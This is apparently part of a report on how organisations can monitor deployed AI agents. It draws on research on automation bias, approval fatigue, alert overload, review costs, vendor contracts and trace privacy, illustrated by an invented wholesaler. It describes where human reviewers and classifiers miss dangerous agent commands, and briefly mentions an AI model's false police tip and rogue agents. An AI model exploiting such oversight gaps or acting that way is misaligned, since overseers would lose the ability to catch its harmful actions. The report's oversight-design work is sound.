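| Review a flagged run afterwards | Several minutes, before the mistake becomes hard to undo | The conduct policy, the original documents and the trade | To correct or reverse the result |
| Supervise the system | Attention, or a reliable alarm, for as long as it runs | What normal activity looks like | To stop the agent without asking anyone first |

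A clerk at Pellworth may do all three in one afternoon. Supervision works only when harm builds up slowly, as with a run of excessive orders, and would have come too late for PocketOS. Review takes the most knowledge. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank's agent that checks new clients, whoever reviews a flag has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which practice at sorting alerts doesn't teach.

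### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, that give people a role in checking government algorithms. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that staff can use their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

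Green argues that none of the three approaches offers much protection. An official who rubber-stamps every decision satisfies the first. The second lets staff overrule the software, but they tend to do so in the wrong cases. US judges often overrode advice to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. London police, by contrast, trusted matches from a live face-recognition system far more than its accuracy justified. The third approach relies partly on explanations of how the software reached its answer, but those explanations can make people trust wrong answers more.

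Green also argues that oversight rules make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a face-recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, even though he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green says that if managers don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

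Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check at the time. A clerk can check an invoice, however, by comparing it with a delivery note. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. Green's argument is therefore stronger against a housing office that asks staff to check an AI's risk scores than against Pellworth. His sources also include an exception, a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

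### When a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. On this scale, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one of the studies, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

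The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35), though only 171 of the results allow the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though this is a correlation.

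Most of the older experiments had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a reviewer does. Pellworth's clerks probably won't improve much on the agent by rereading the same invoice, but they can add information by phoning the warehouse to ask how many pallets arrived.

### Automation bias among trained people

Neither training nor experience removes automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and that the gap was 14 points after statistical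 adjustment.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

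Pathology experts resisted misleading AI advice better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They first judged whether a tissue sample was above or below a threshold for tumour cells, and then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, the advice changed 29 judgements from wrong to right and 38, or about 7% of the assessments, from right to wrong.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of studies on AI explanations, counted nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker where experts did their usual work. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, so those studies may exaggerate the problem for Pellworth's clerks. But the trial and the mammogram study set the AI to be wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, which gave people far more reason to stay suspicious than an agent that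 is wrong 2% of the time would.

The type of mistake also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits, about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted, though the rules were on the screen. Harle's invoice was a mistake of this third kind, because every number on it was genuine. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, but workers who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

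### Approving one command after another

Approval gates require people to make the same kind of judgement many times a day. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users by default to approve its commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

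Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

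The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. They did better on the commands it blocked, catching 15%. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a mock environment, where deleting a folder would have done them no harm. People protecting their own company's database might check more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

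Users pay more attention to some requests than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down for taste rather than safety, but a plan at least describes the job in a way a person can judge.

Many experienced users stop approving each step and supervise instead. Blockchain News, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, writes that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with about 5%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cautions that part of the shift to automatic approval may be people changing a default setting they dislike. People who no longer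 get approval requests must interrupt to object, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. The figures don't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

### Alert overload

Hospital software has interrupted people with warnings for much longer. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. They received about 1.3 million reminders, such as those about vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

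Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit. The rate with three reminders per visit would therefore be about half the rate with one (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

Clinicians with more patient visits were no less likely to accept reminders, and new reminders didn't lose their effect over the months. The study compares clinicians with one another and doesn't show which ignored reminders mattered. Still, it suggests that Pellworth should worry less about how busy its clerks are than about how many flags each invoice sets off and how many of those repeat a question somebody has already answered.

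Real threats can be extremely rare among cybersecurity alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners for *99% False Positives* and found that most supposed false alarms were correct detections of something with a legitimate explanation. Pellworth's order for 600 boxes of bin liners triggered this kind of alarm. If the buyer records that a hotel is opening, the detector can use that information the next time the hotel needs a large delivery.

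### Forty-nine flags a day

Pellworth's hypothetical detector raises 49 flags a day, nine of them real breaches. A reviewer can read a trace and the email behind it in six minutes. A review that also includes opening the delivery note and payment history, and sometimes phoning a supplier, takes closer to ten. At ten minutes each, 49 reviews take just over eight hours, one person's whole working day, compared with 98 minutes at two minutes each.

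In two minutes a clerk can skim the trace and read the agent's stated reason. Suppose four of the nine breaches are visible there, such as a wrong date, and five depend on another document or a close reading of the rule. If the clerks caught these at roughly the rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment, 80% and 31%, they would find

4 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.31 ≈ 4.8

of the nine. Suppose a ten-minute review finds eight. The detector has already missed one breach in ten, so Pellworth would catch about 48% of all breaches with short reviews and 80% with long ones.

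Each day, short reviews save six and a half hours, worth about €260 at €40 an hour, but miss about three more breaches. They are worthwhile only if the average missed breach costs less than about €80. A wrong delivery date may cost less than that, but a double payment usually costs far more.

Direct evidence on time pressure is less clear than this arithmetic. In the pathology experiment, a time limit did not change the rate of automation bias, about 7%, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers who took longer were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and attitude to AI, but without that adjustment, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated.

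Pellworth's clerks and buyers have about four hours a day to review flags. If 17 of the 49 flags concern payments or orders, they can spend ten minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the 32 about emails, for a total of 234 minutes.

When only about one in 41 flags is real, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98% of the time, so a manager can't judge reviewers by how often they are right.

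### How far reviewers agree

One common check on platforms is to give two reviewers the same cases and compare their answers. Suppose two of Pellworth's clerks separately judge 100 flags. Both call 10 of them breaches and 74 acceptable. Of the other 16, each clerk calls eight breaches that the other calls acceptable. They agree on 84%, but much of this could be chance. Each clerk calls 18% of the flags breaches, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on 0.18² + 0.82², or about 70.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they close:

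(0.84 − 0.705) ÷ (1 − 0.705) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so 0.46 is moderate. The 16 disputed flags are also useful, because some will show where the conduct policy is unclear and needs another borderline example.

Beck and colleagues warn that high agreement may also overstate quality when all the reviewers have seen the same AI suggestion. For example, two clerks who both read the agent's stated reason may agree that Harle's second payment was fine, even if it was not.

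### What the work does to reviewers

*I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) summarises research showing that the material content moderators review can traumatise them. Quotas, accuracy targets, low pay and a lack of support make this worse. Shulruff and Menking also interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals, mostly experienced people in middle or senior jobs, and found other strains, including responsibility with limited autonomy and colleagues who misunderstand the work.

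The risk of trauma from disturbing material mostly doesn't apply to an office like Pellworth's, where reviewers read invoices. It could apply to hospital staff who review a chatbot's conversations with suicidal patients, or council staff who check summaries of child abuse cases. These staff need the protections that researchers recommend for moderators, such as a clear warning before they take the job, limits on exposure and regular contact with colleagues.

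People in any office can face repetition, quotas and blame for a system someone else chose. Security analysts, who mostly look at logs rather than violence, also report high rates of burnout. But Shulruff and Menking's interviewees liked parts of their work, such as protecting people and solving hard problems. A clerk who sees a flag lead to a better rule gets more of that satisfaction than one who only clears a queue.

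### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Planted test cases** are a good way to measure review. Anthropic's experiment used them to measure what the 97% approval rate couldn't. Pellworth could add two fake invoices a week to the review queue, after setting the payment system to refuse them. If clerks caught 14 of the first 20, the best estimate of their recall would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 points. After a year of testing, the margin would be about 9 points. Planted cases may also keep people alert, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that. Staff should know that the tests exist, and managers should use the results to fix the queue before using them to judge anyone.

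**Independent double review** has less evidence behind it, because none of the experiments above tested it. If two clerks separately spent two minutes on each flag, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would find about 6.5 of the nine breaches instead of 4.8. If both always missed the same rule-based breaches, they would find about 5.4. The second reviewer should therefore be someone with different knowledge, such as a warehouse supervisor who knows about deliveries, and shouldn't see the first reviewer's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that reviewers do better when they decide before seeing the AI's answer, so Pellworth could hide the agent's stated reason until the clerk has decided.

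**Approval gates only for irreversible actions** would mean fewer requests, and Anthropic's testers did better early in a session. But even then they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fewer gates aren't enough. The request should include the fact most likely to change the answer. A clerk might approve "Release invoice 4471-B?" without thinking, but would probably stop at "Pay Harle €1,960 on top of €1,840 for the same delivery?" Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who had to enter a correction with every rejection rejected fewer figures. Their overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but a clerk who lets a bad payment through to avoid filling in a form could cost Pellworth a lot of money.

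**Limits on queue length** have some support from hospital evidence. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number by 75%, and clinicians accepted the system more readily. The review doesn't report whether any of the roughly four important alerts per admission were also lost. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that the evidence for related remedies, such as ranking alerts by severity, shows only that they are feasible at single sites. A limit also needs a rule for handling the flags that exceed it. Pellworth already keeps unreviewed payments on hold, and the IT manager can look for the detector that caused the overflow.

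**Protected authority to refuse** is necessary for all three jobs, but Green's judges had it and still often used it badly. It does more good when reviewers also have the time and the documents to know when to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, so managers should choose carefully what they hold people accountable for. If Pellworth criticises clerks for late payments but never for bad ones, the clerks will approve too much. Pellworth could promise that nobody's appraisal will suffer for an honest but unnecessary hold or shutdown. When a bad payment gets through, the compliance manager should first ask how many flags the clerk had that day and what the screen showed.

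## What changes when the organisation is not a large technology platform?

A large platform owns the service it monitors. Pellworth can reword its approval requests and shorten its review queue in an afternoon because it controls both, but it has much less control over the model behind its agent and almost none over the AI features inside software it buys.

| | Large platform | Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
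| Volume | Millions of posts, listings or messages a day | 2,000 runs a day |
| Specialist staff | Sometimes thousands | Nobody who does only this work |
| Access to the model | Can train and change its own classifiers | Sends text to a model and gets text back |
| Logs | Holds the records of its own service | Holds its purchasing agent's traces, but not those of AI features in bought software |
| Power to change the product | Its engineers can add a delay, a warning or a report button | Can change its own procedures, but has to ask a supplier for anything else |

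Platforms buy in a lot of this work, so the gap in staff between them and an ordinary organisation is narrower than it looks. *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus, 2025) sorts these services into identification (reviewing content), tooling (software that runs the queues and reports) and expertise (advice on policies and teams). Start-ups began selling automated detection in the mid-2010s, but customers wanted classifiers for their own rules and few could afford them. Advocates of language models say that one model can now apply most written policies without retraining. If so, Pellworth gains more than most platforms, because no vendor would have trained a classifier for its rules about pallet deposits.

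### Where an ordinary deployer has it easier

Pellworth knows which employees can give its agent instructions, and the agent has only three jobs, whereas strangers can join a social network under false names and post about anything. The agent's work is also easier to check. A clerk can check a payment against a delivery note or an order against a stock count, but two moderators may never agree on whether a joke is harassment. If the agent misbehaves, Pellworth can switch it off and do the urgent work by hand.

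Many teams that build agents seem to seek out these conditions. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people behind 86 agents in use or on trial. About half of the agents (52%) mainly served the organisation's own employees. Teams said they started with colleagues because mistakes did less harm there and someone was there to notice them. In 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents could only read data, or could reach live systems only after passing automatic checks. Two-thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for checks that a live chat would not.

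Some tasks are still hard to check. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, and the team learns of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval comes late.

Of the 31 teams that reported how they judged whether the agent was right, 74% used human checking, 52% used a language model as judge and 42% used fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that used a model as judge also used human review, for example by sending experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed test set. People miss many planted errors in experiments, so the heavy reliance on human checking is a weakness unless reviewers have time and the right documents.

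Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as estimates of how common each practice is. They recruited respondents through their own networks and at events for people who build agents, so a firm that bought its agent ready-made and rarely looks at it is unlikely to have answered.

### The barriers practitioners report

Participants in NIST's workshops said that qualified people were hard to hire and existing staff hard to train. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", according to Rao and colleagues. Others said that companies avoid monitoring because of its cost.

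That cost is difficult to estimate. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews reports on AI that hospitals use for paperwork, scheduling and similar tasks, and finds no cost estimate that another hospital could adopt. The available figures suggest that computing is the cheap part. A tool that drafts nurses' handover notes at three Taiwanese hospitals cost about $1,900 to $2,500 a month to run, but nurses had to inspect, correct and confirm each draft. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford's hospitals spend about $1,500 a month on the language models behind ChatEHR, an assistant that answers questions about a patient's record. That sum excludes the cost of the engineers, data scientists and clinicians who built the system and check it. A manager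 who bases a monitoring budget on the supplier's price list will therefore set aside far too little.

Cost is only one reason hospitals neglect to test their AI. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists others that researchers have suggested, including underestimating the harm, having no financial incentive to test and believing that nobody requires the tests.

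Responsibility is often unclear even where there is money. Experts interviewed for one of the studies in Wang and Wang's review described a "responsibility vacuum", in which monitoring was patchy and undervalued. In the US hospital survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Four bodies may check a model thoroughly, or each may assume that another is doing it. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) set out Stanford's answer, which is to write down for each measure when someone will review it, who must act if it changes and what that person will do. They acknowledge that the effort is a problem for health systems with limited resources, but naming one person per measure is among the easier parts.

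Staff use of personal AI accounts is harder to deal with, because it leaves the organisation nothing to review. Suppose one of Pellworth's buyers pastes a supplier's contract into a chatbot on her phone and acts on its summary. Pellworth has no record of this, and a company it has no agreement with now has the contract's prices. Blocking the chatbot's website on the office network won't stop her from using it on her phone.

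An approved tool that is just as convenient would probably do more. In January 2024 Stanford gave staff a secure website with a choice of language models, but having to copy and paste from patients' records limited its use. ChatEHR, which sits inside the record system, had more than 1,000 trained users and 23,000 sessions within about three months of its wide release. These figures show demand for a convenient approved tool, but not how much personal use it replaced. Pellworth could also ask each team every quarter which AI tools they use, and promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer.

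### Who sees what

A software vendor often stands between the provider and the deployer, selling a product built on the provider's model. Arrangements vary, but this is a common division:

| Evidence | Model provider | Software vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the model | Knows in advance | Knows if the provider announces it | Knows if the vendor passes on the news or its own tests show a difference |
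| The product's hidden instructions | Receives them with each request | Wrote them | Usually can't see them |
| What happened in one run | Has the text sent to the model, for as long as it keeps it | Has the whole run, if it keeps traces | Has whatever the product lets it export |
| The same fault elsewhere | Can look across many products | Can look across its customers | Has only its own cases |
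| Whether the result was right | Can rarely tell | Can sometimes tell | Can check the delivery note or examine the patient |

Suppose the translation tool that Pellworth's sales staff use starts turning "cases" into "bottles" in emails to a French hotel. Neither the provider nor the vendor has reason to suspect a mistake, because the provider has only a fluent French sentence and the vendor only a completed request. Pellworth alone hears from the hotel, which expected twelve bottles of detergent and received twelve cases, but Pellworth has no trace to show whether the clerk or the tool made the mistake.

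*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and stability, while hospitals check whether the tool is safe in their daily work. An incident at UW Health, a hospital group in Wisconsin, shows why the hospitals' checks are necessary. The group uses software that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. After a change to a template, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%, according to Wang and Wang. A check that the software was running would probably have missed the fall, but the group's monitoring, which included a weekly review, detected it. Staff then redesigned the template and retrained the doctors who used it.

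Deployers can't assume that suppliers are doing their share of the monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after launch. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) states that most AI tools used in radiology lack robust performance monitoring.

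Complaints won't fill the gap either. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rate its answers, and two-thirds of their ratings are positive. Shah and colleagues compared the summaries in a 10% sample of conversations with the patients' records, and half of the summaries contained at least two claims that the record contradicted or didn't support. Stanford could measure this because it built ChatEHR itself and keeps the logs. It also reruns its tests for routine automated tasks whenever a provider updates or retires a model.

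Most hospitals are in a weaker position. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplies their patient-record software. If that company won't share its logs, the hospital can switch off the model, but it can't credibly threaten to change suppliers, because that would mean replacing the whole record system.

### What to ask for in a contract

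**Notice of changes** gives a deployer time to test. Pellworth runs its 200 stored cases every Monday, so two weeks' notice would allow two runs on the new version before the switch. The contract should cover changes to hidden instructions and filters as well as to the model, and should let Pellworth stay on the old version for a while if the new one does worse. One team in Pan and colleagues' study had to keep older models running because newer ones broke its agent's work. Participants at NIST's workshops also had trouble keeping up with new features that vendors added to existing products, so vendors should deliver new features switched off.

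**Access to logs** should cover the documents the system read and the tools it called, because a list of final answers would not have explained Harle's double payment. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that customers who can see only inputs and outputs can't keep rigorous audit logs, and asks cloud companies to offer controlled access to more evidence without revealing how their models work inside. Until they do, a buyer can test the vendor before signing. Pellworth could run a trial task on a Tuesday and ask for its full trace on the Wednesday. If the vendor takes a week to produce one trace during a sales campaign, it is unlikely to be quicker during an incident. Cillian Kieran, head of the AI governance company Ethyca, similarly advises buyers to make vendors show the controls that operate while a system runs, according to IT Brew's *Should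 IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*

**Notice of incidents** should include faults at other customers that could also affect the deployer, since it has no other way to learn of them. Vendors have little reason to volunteer this, and participants told NIST that organisations lack incentives to report incidents. A deadline of, say, two working days is easier to enforce than a promise to report "promptly". Deployers should also have to report failures to the provider, which may not otherwise know how its model is failing.

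**Data retention** by a vendor preserves evidence of mistakes, but the longer the vendor keeps Pellworth's data, the more there is to leak. Pellworth can resolve this conflict by copying each trace into its own store every night and requiring the vendor to delete its copy after 30 days. The contract should also say whether the vendor or provider may train models on the data. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data, and interviewed teams relied on contracts to stop providers from training on it.

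Contracts should also cover the end of the relationship. A government hospital in Southeast Asia launched an information chatbot for its staff in December 2023 and closed it in February 2025, because few people used it and other systems did similar things. Wang and Wang recommend agreeing in advance who will export the data, shut the system down and pay for the transition, although none of the studies they reviewed tested which exit terms work.

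A small customer may have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but it can compare vendors on those terms and keep its own evidence. Whatever the vendor records, Pellworth's accounting software logs each payment and its mail server keeps each email. These records would show what the agent did, though not everything it had read.

### Traces also record employees

A trace of Pellworth's purchasing agent records which buyer asked for an order, when, and in what words. The review log records how long each clerk spent on each flag. In ten minutes, a manager could use that log to rank the clerks by speed, which the clerks never agreed to when the firm bought the agent.

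Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-checking company Trua, told IT Brew that companies should use digital tokens to tie an agent's actions to particular employees. This would help Pellworth find out who told the agent to place a fraudulent order, but the traces would also identify the employee behind every ordinary order.

Removing names does not always hide who someone is. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details of activity can help identify a person without a name. Pellworth has three accounts clerks, so anyone who knows the rota could work out who approved an invoice at 16:40 on a Thursday. Publishing averages would also reveal a good deal about each clerk, whereas a platform with millions of users can publish them and reveal almost nothing about any one person.

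Pellworth therefore depends on its limits on who can read which traces, and it could add two more safeguards. The system could record every time someone opens a trace, which would show if a manager had looked out of curiosity. Reports to managers could describe the agent's errors and the length of the queue, and leave out figures for individual clerks.

These limits can slow an investigation. If a fraudster takes over a buyer's login, the pattern may be visible only when all of that buyer's runs are viewed together. An automated check can review every buyer's runs this way and show a person the buyer's name only when it finds something odd.

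Pellworth can't honestly promise that traces will never count against an employee. Suppose a reviewer opens a flagged order and finds that a buyer told the agent to split it in two to get round a limit. Ignoring this would make the limit pointless. It can promise, however, that managers won't search the traces for misconduct, and that an employee will see the whole trace and have a chance to explain before anyone decides anything.

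Retention rules involve a similar trade-off. If Pellworth deleted ordinary email traces after 30 days instead of 90, it would hold a third as much information about its staff. But Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false police tip, and a 30-day limit would have deleted the relevant traces by then. As a compromise, Pellworth could replace employees' names with codes after 30 days, let only the compliance manager hold the key, and delete the traces after 90. Payment traces, which Pellworth keeps for 18 months, could follow the same pattern.

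Staff should know all this before the agent starts work. If they think the approved tool is there to watch them, some may go back to chatbots on their phones.

### Who should run it?

The department that uses the agent is the obvious choice to oversee it, because its staff know what a normal order looks like and can correct a bad one quickly. But they also benefit from the agent. At Pellworth, for example, it can help buyers meet their savings targets.

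Security staff already collect logs and answer alarms at night. However, their tools and habits are aimed at intruders, and an agent that splits an order uses a valid login. They may also have set the agent's permissions, so they would be criticising their own work if they found the permissions too wide. IT departments can have the same problem. Stanford put its data science team inside IT, which gave the team direct access to the people who run the network and the record system. It also means that the people who built ChatEHR measure its errors, though it is somewhat reassuring that they published an unflattering error rate.

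Risk and compliance teams are further from the agent's work, so they have less to gain from its success, but they also know less about that work. A compliance team is also tempted to define breaches narrowly, because each one it records could later be used as evidence against the organisation. One of NIST's participants asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance so often fails.

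An outside contractor can supply skills that a small firm can't hire, but the way the firm pays affects what the contractor finds. A contractor paid for each flag it reviews earns more if the detector is noisy, while one on a fixed fee has less work to do if the detector raises few flags. If the head of purchasing decides whether to renew the contract, the contractor may hesitate to criticise the AI purchasing agent. Contractors also benefit when the problem sounds serious. In Alspach (2026), *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, an executive at Optiv, which sells security services, calls rogue agents "a repeatable risk pattern" and says many organisations have no reliable list of their agents. Her point about the list is still sound, and a firm can make one without hiring anyone.

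The conflict of interest is sharpest when one vendor sells both the agent and its monitor. That vendor can see more of the system than anyone else, but every breach its monitor reports is evidence against its own product. The arrangement can still be useful. Employees of UW Health's vendor, for example, co-wrote the study that reported the fall to 35%. But the deployer should keep at least one check that the vendor didn't build and can't adjust. At Pellworth, this is the nightly comparison of payments with deliveries.

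Dependence on a vendor can also grow over time. Shulruff and colleagues warn that once a vendor's software handles a platform's detection, appeals and reports, switching becomes expensive and it is harder to say who is accountable. The same would be true of a wholesaler. An organisation that buys in the work is still responsible for it. Evgeny Zaretskov, chief security officer of the software company SOFTSWISS, told ITPro that the company chose the system and "decided what authority to give it".

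Whoever runs the monitor has to check it too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automated observer that failed silently ten times while monitoring a working AI agent. In one failure it reported a defect that did not exist, and in another it twice reported a working part of the system as faulty. The paper's first draft listed only eight failures, and someone found the other two by comparing the draft with the record of software changes.

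The best arrangement is probably for the department that uses the agent to review flags, IT to run the detectors, and someone outside both to sample the unflagged runs and hear appeals. Banks have long split oversight of their quantitative models in a similar way between front-line staff, a risk team and internal auditors, which they call the three lines of defence. Chang and colleagues see a parallel in hospitals that make several bodies responsible for evaluating AI. Pellworth is already close to this arrangement, since its finance controller hears appeals but reviews no flags.

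### Three designs of different sizes

The three organisations below, like Pellworth, are invented, and so are their hours. The hours cover checking but not the time spent correcting mistakes.

| | Heating-repair firm, 50 staff | Regional hospital, 300 beds | Bank, 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in use | A bought assistant that answers customers and books visits: 300 runs a week | A sepsis score, a tool that drafts 1,500 discharge summaries a week, and an ordering agent | An agent that checks new business customers' documents: 10,000 runs a week |
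| Staff time | 2 hours a week, plus 1 hour a month | 32 hours a week | 200 hours a week |
| Main checks | Bookings against the calendar; quotes against the price list; a small random sample | Summaries against patients' records; sepsis alerts against diagnoses; orders against stock | Fixed rules on every run; human review of flags; a random sample that staff decide afresh |
| Who can stop it | Office manager | Any senior clinician on duty, or IT | Any shift leader, or the risk team |
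| What it would miss | Rare wrong answers; changes inside the vendor's product | Errors already in the record; harm after patients go home | Good customers who give up; faults that other banks share |

At the heating firm, the office manager reads 20 random runs a week, which takes an hour at three minutes each. She spends half an hour comparing bookings and quotes with the firm's own records, and another half-hour on complaints. Once a month she asks the assistant 20 standard questions, such as whether the firm repairs oil boilers, and looks for changed answers. If the assistant gives one customer a week a wrong answer that doesn't show up in a booking or a quote, her sample will include one of them about once every 15 weeks. The assistant can't take payments or offer discounts, and those limits matter more than any of these checks. The office manager also owns the assistant, reviews it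 and hears complaints about it. The firm is too small to separate those jobs completely, but one of the directors could take over the complaints.

The hospital's largest task is comparing 60 discharge summaries a week with the patients' records, which takes 15 hours at 15 minutes each. Nurses spend four hours reviewing sepsis alerts and missed cases, supplies staff spend four hours on orders, and IT staff spend six hours on logs and tests. A clinician, a data analyst and an IT manager then meet for an hour. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, reports that some organisations share responsibility for each model among three people in these roles, but says most health systems aren't yet staffed or funded for comprehensive monitoring. A regional hospital without a data analyst could share one with nearby hospitals.

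At the weekly meeting, the three could go through the signals that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests for hospitals, such as clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the AI, IT support requests, near misses and changes in how long results take. The paper also recommends extra reviews after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a software update. For a written policy, the hospital could start from the Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) and the template it accompanies, both meant for hospitals of any size.

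If the drafting tool made unsupported claims as often as ChatEHR did, the 60 summaries sampled each week would contain about 140 of them. That is enough to show a trend in common errors, but 60 summaries are far too few to find a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000. The sample may also include very few patients from small groups. The Kansas Health Institute warns that rural communities are underrepresented in the data behind AI systems, which makes harm to them harder to detect. The hospital could sample more summaries from its rural clinics and correct for this when it calculates an overall error rate.

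The bank's detectors flag 4% of runs. Front-line staff spend 15 minutes on each of the 400 weekly flags, or 100 hours a week. Each week the risk team also picks 150 runs at random and decides each application from the original documents, without seeing the agent's answer, which takes 50 hours at 20 minutes each. The team spends another 40 hours running tests, checking for drift and comparing refusal rates between kinds of customer. Internal auditors spend an average of ten hours checking that all this work was done. The total is about five full-time jobs. The bank keeps full traces only for flagged, sampled and refused applications.

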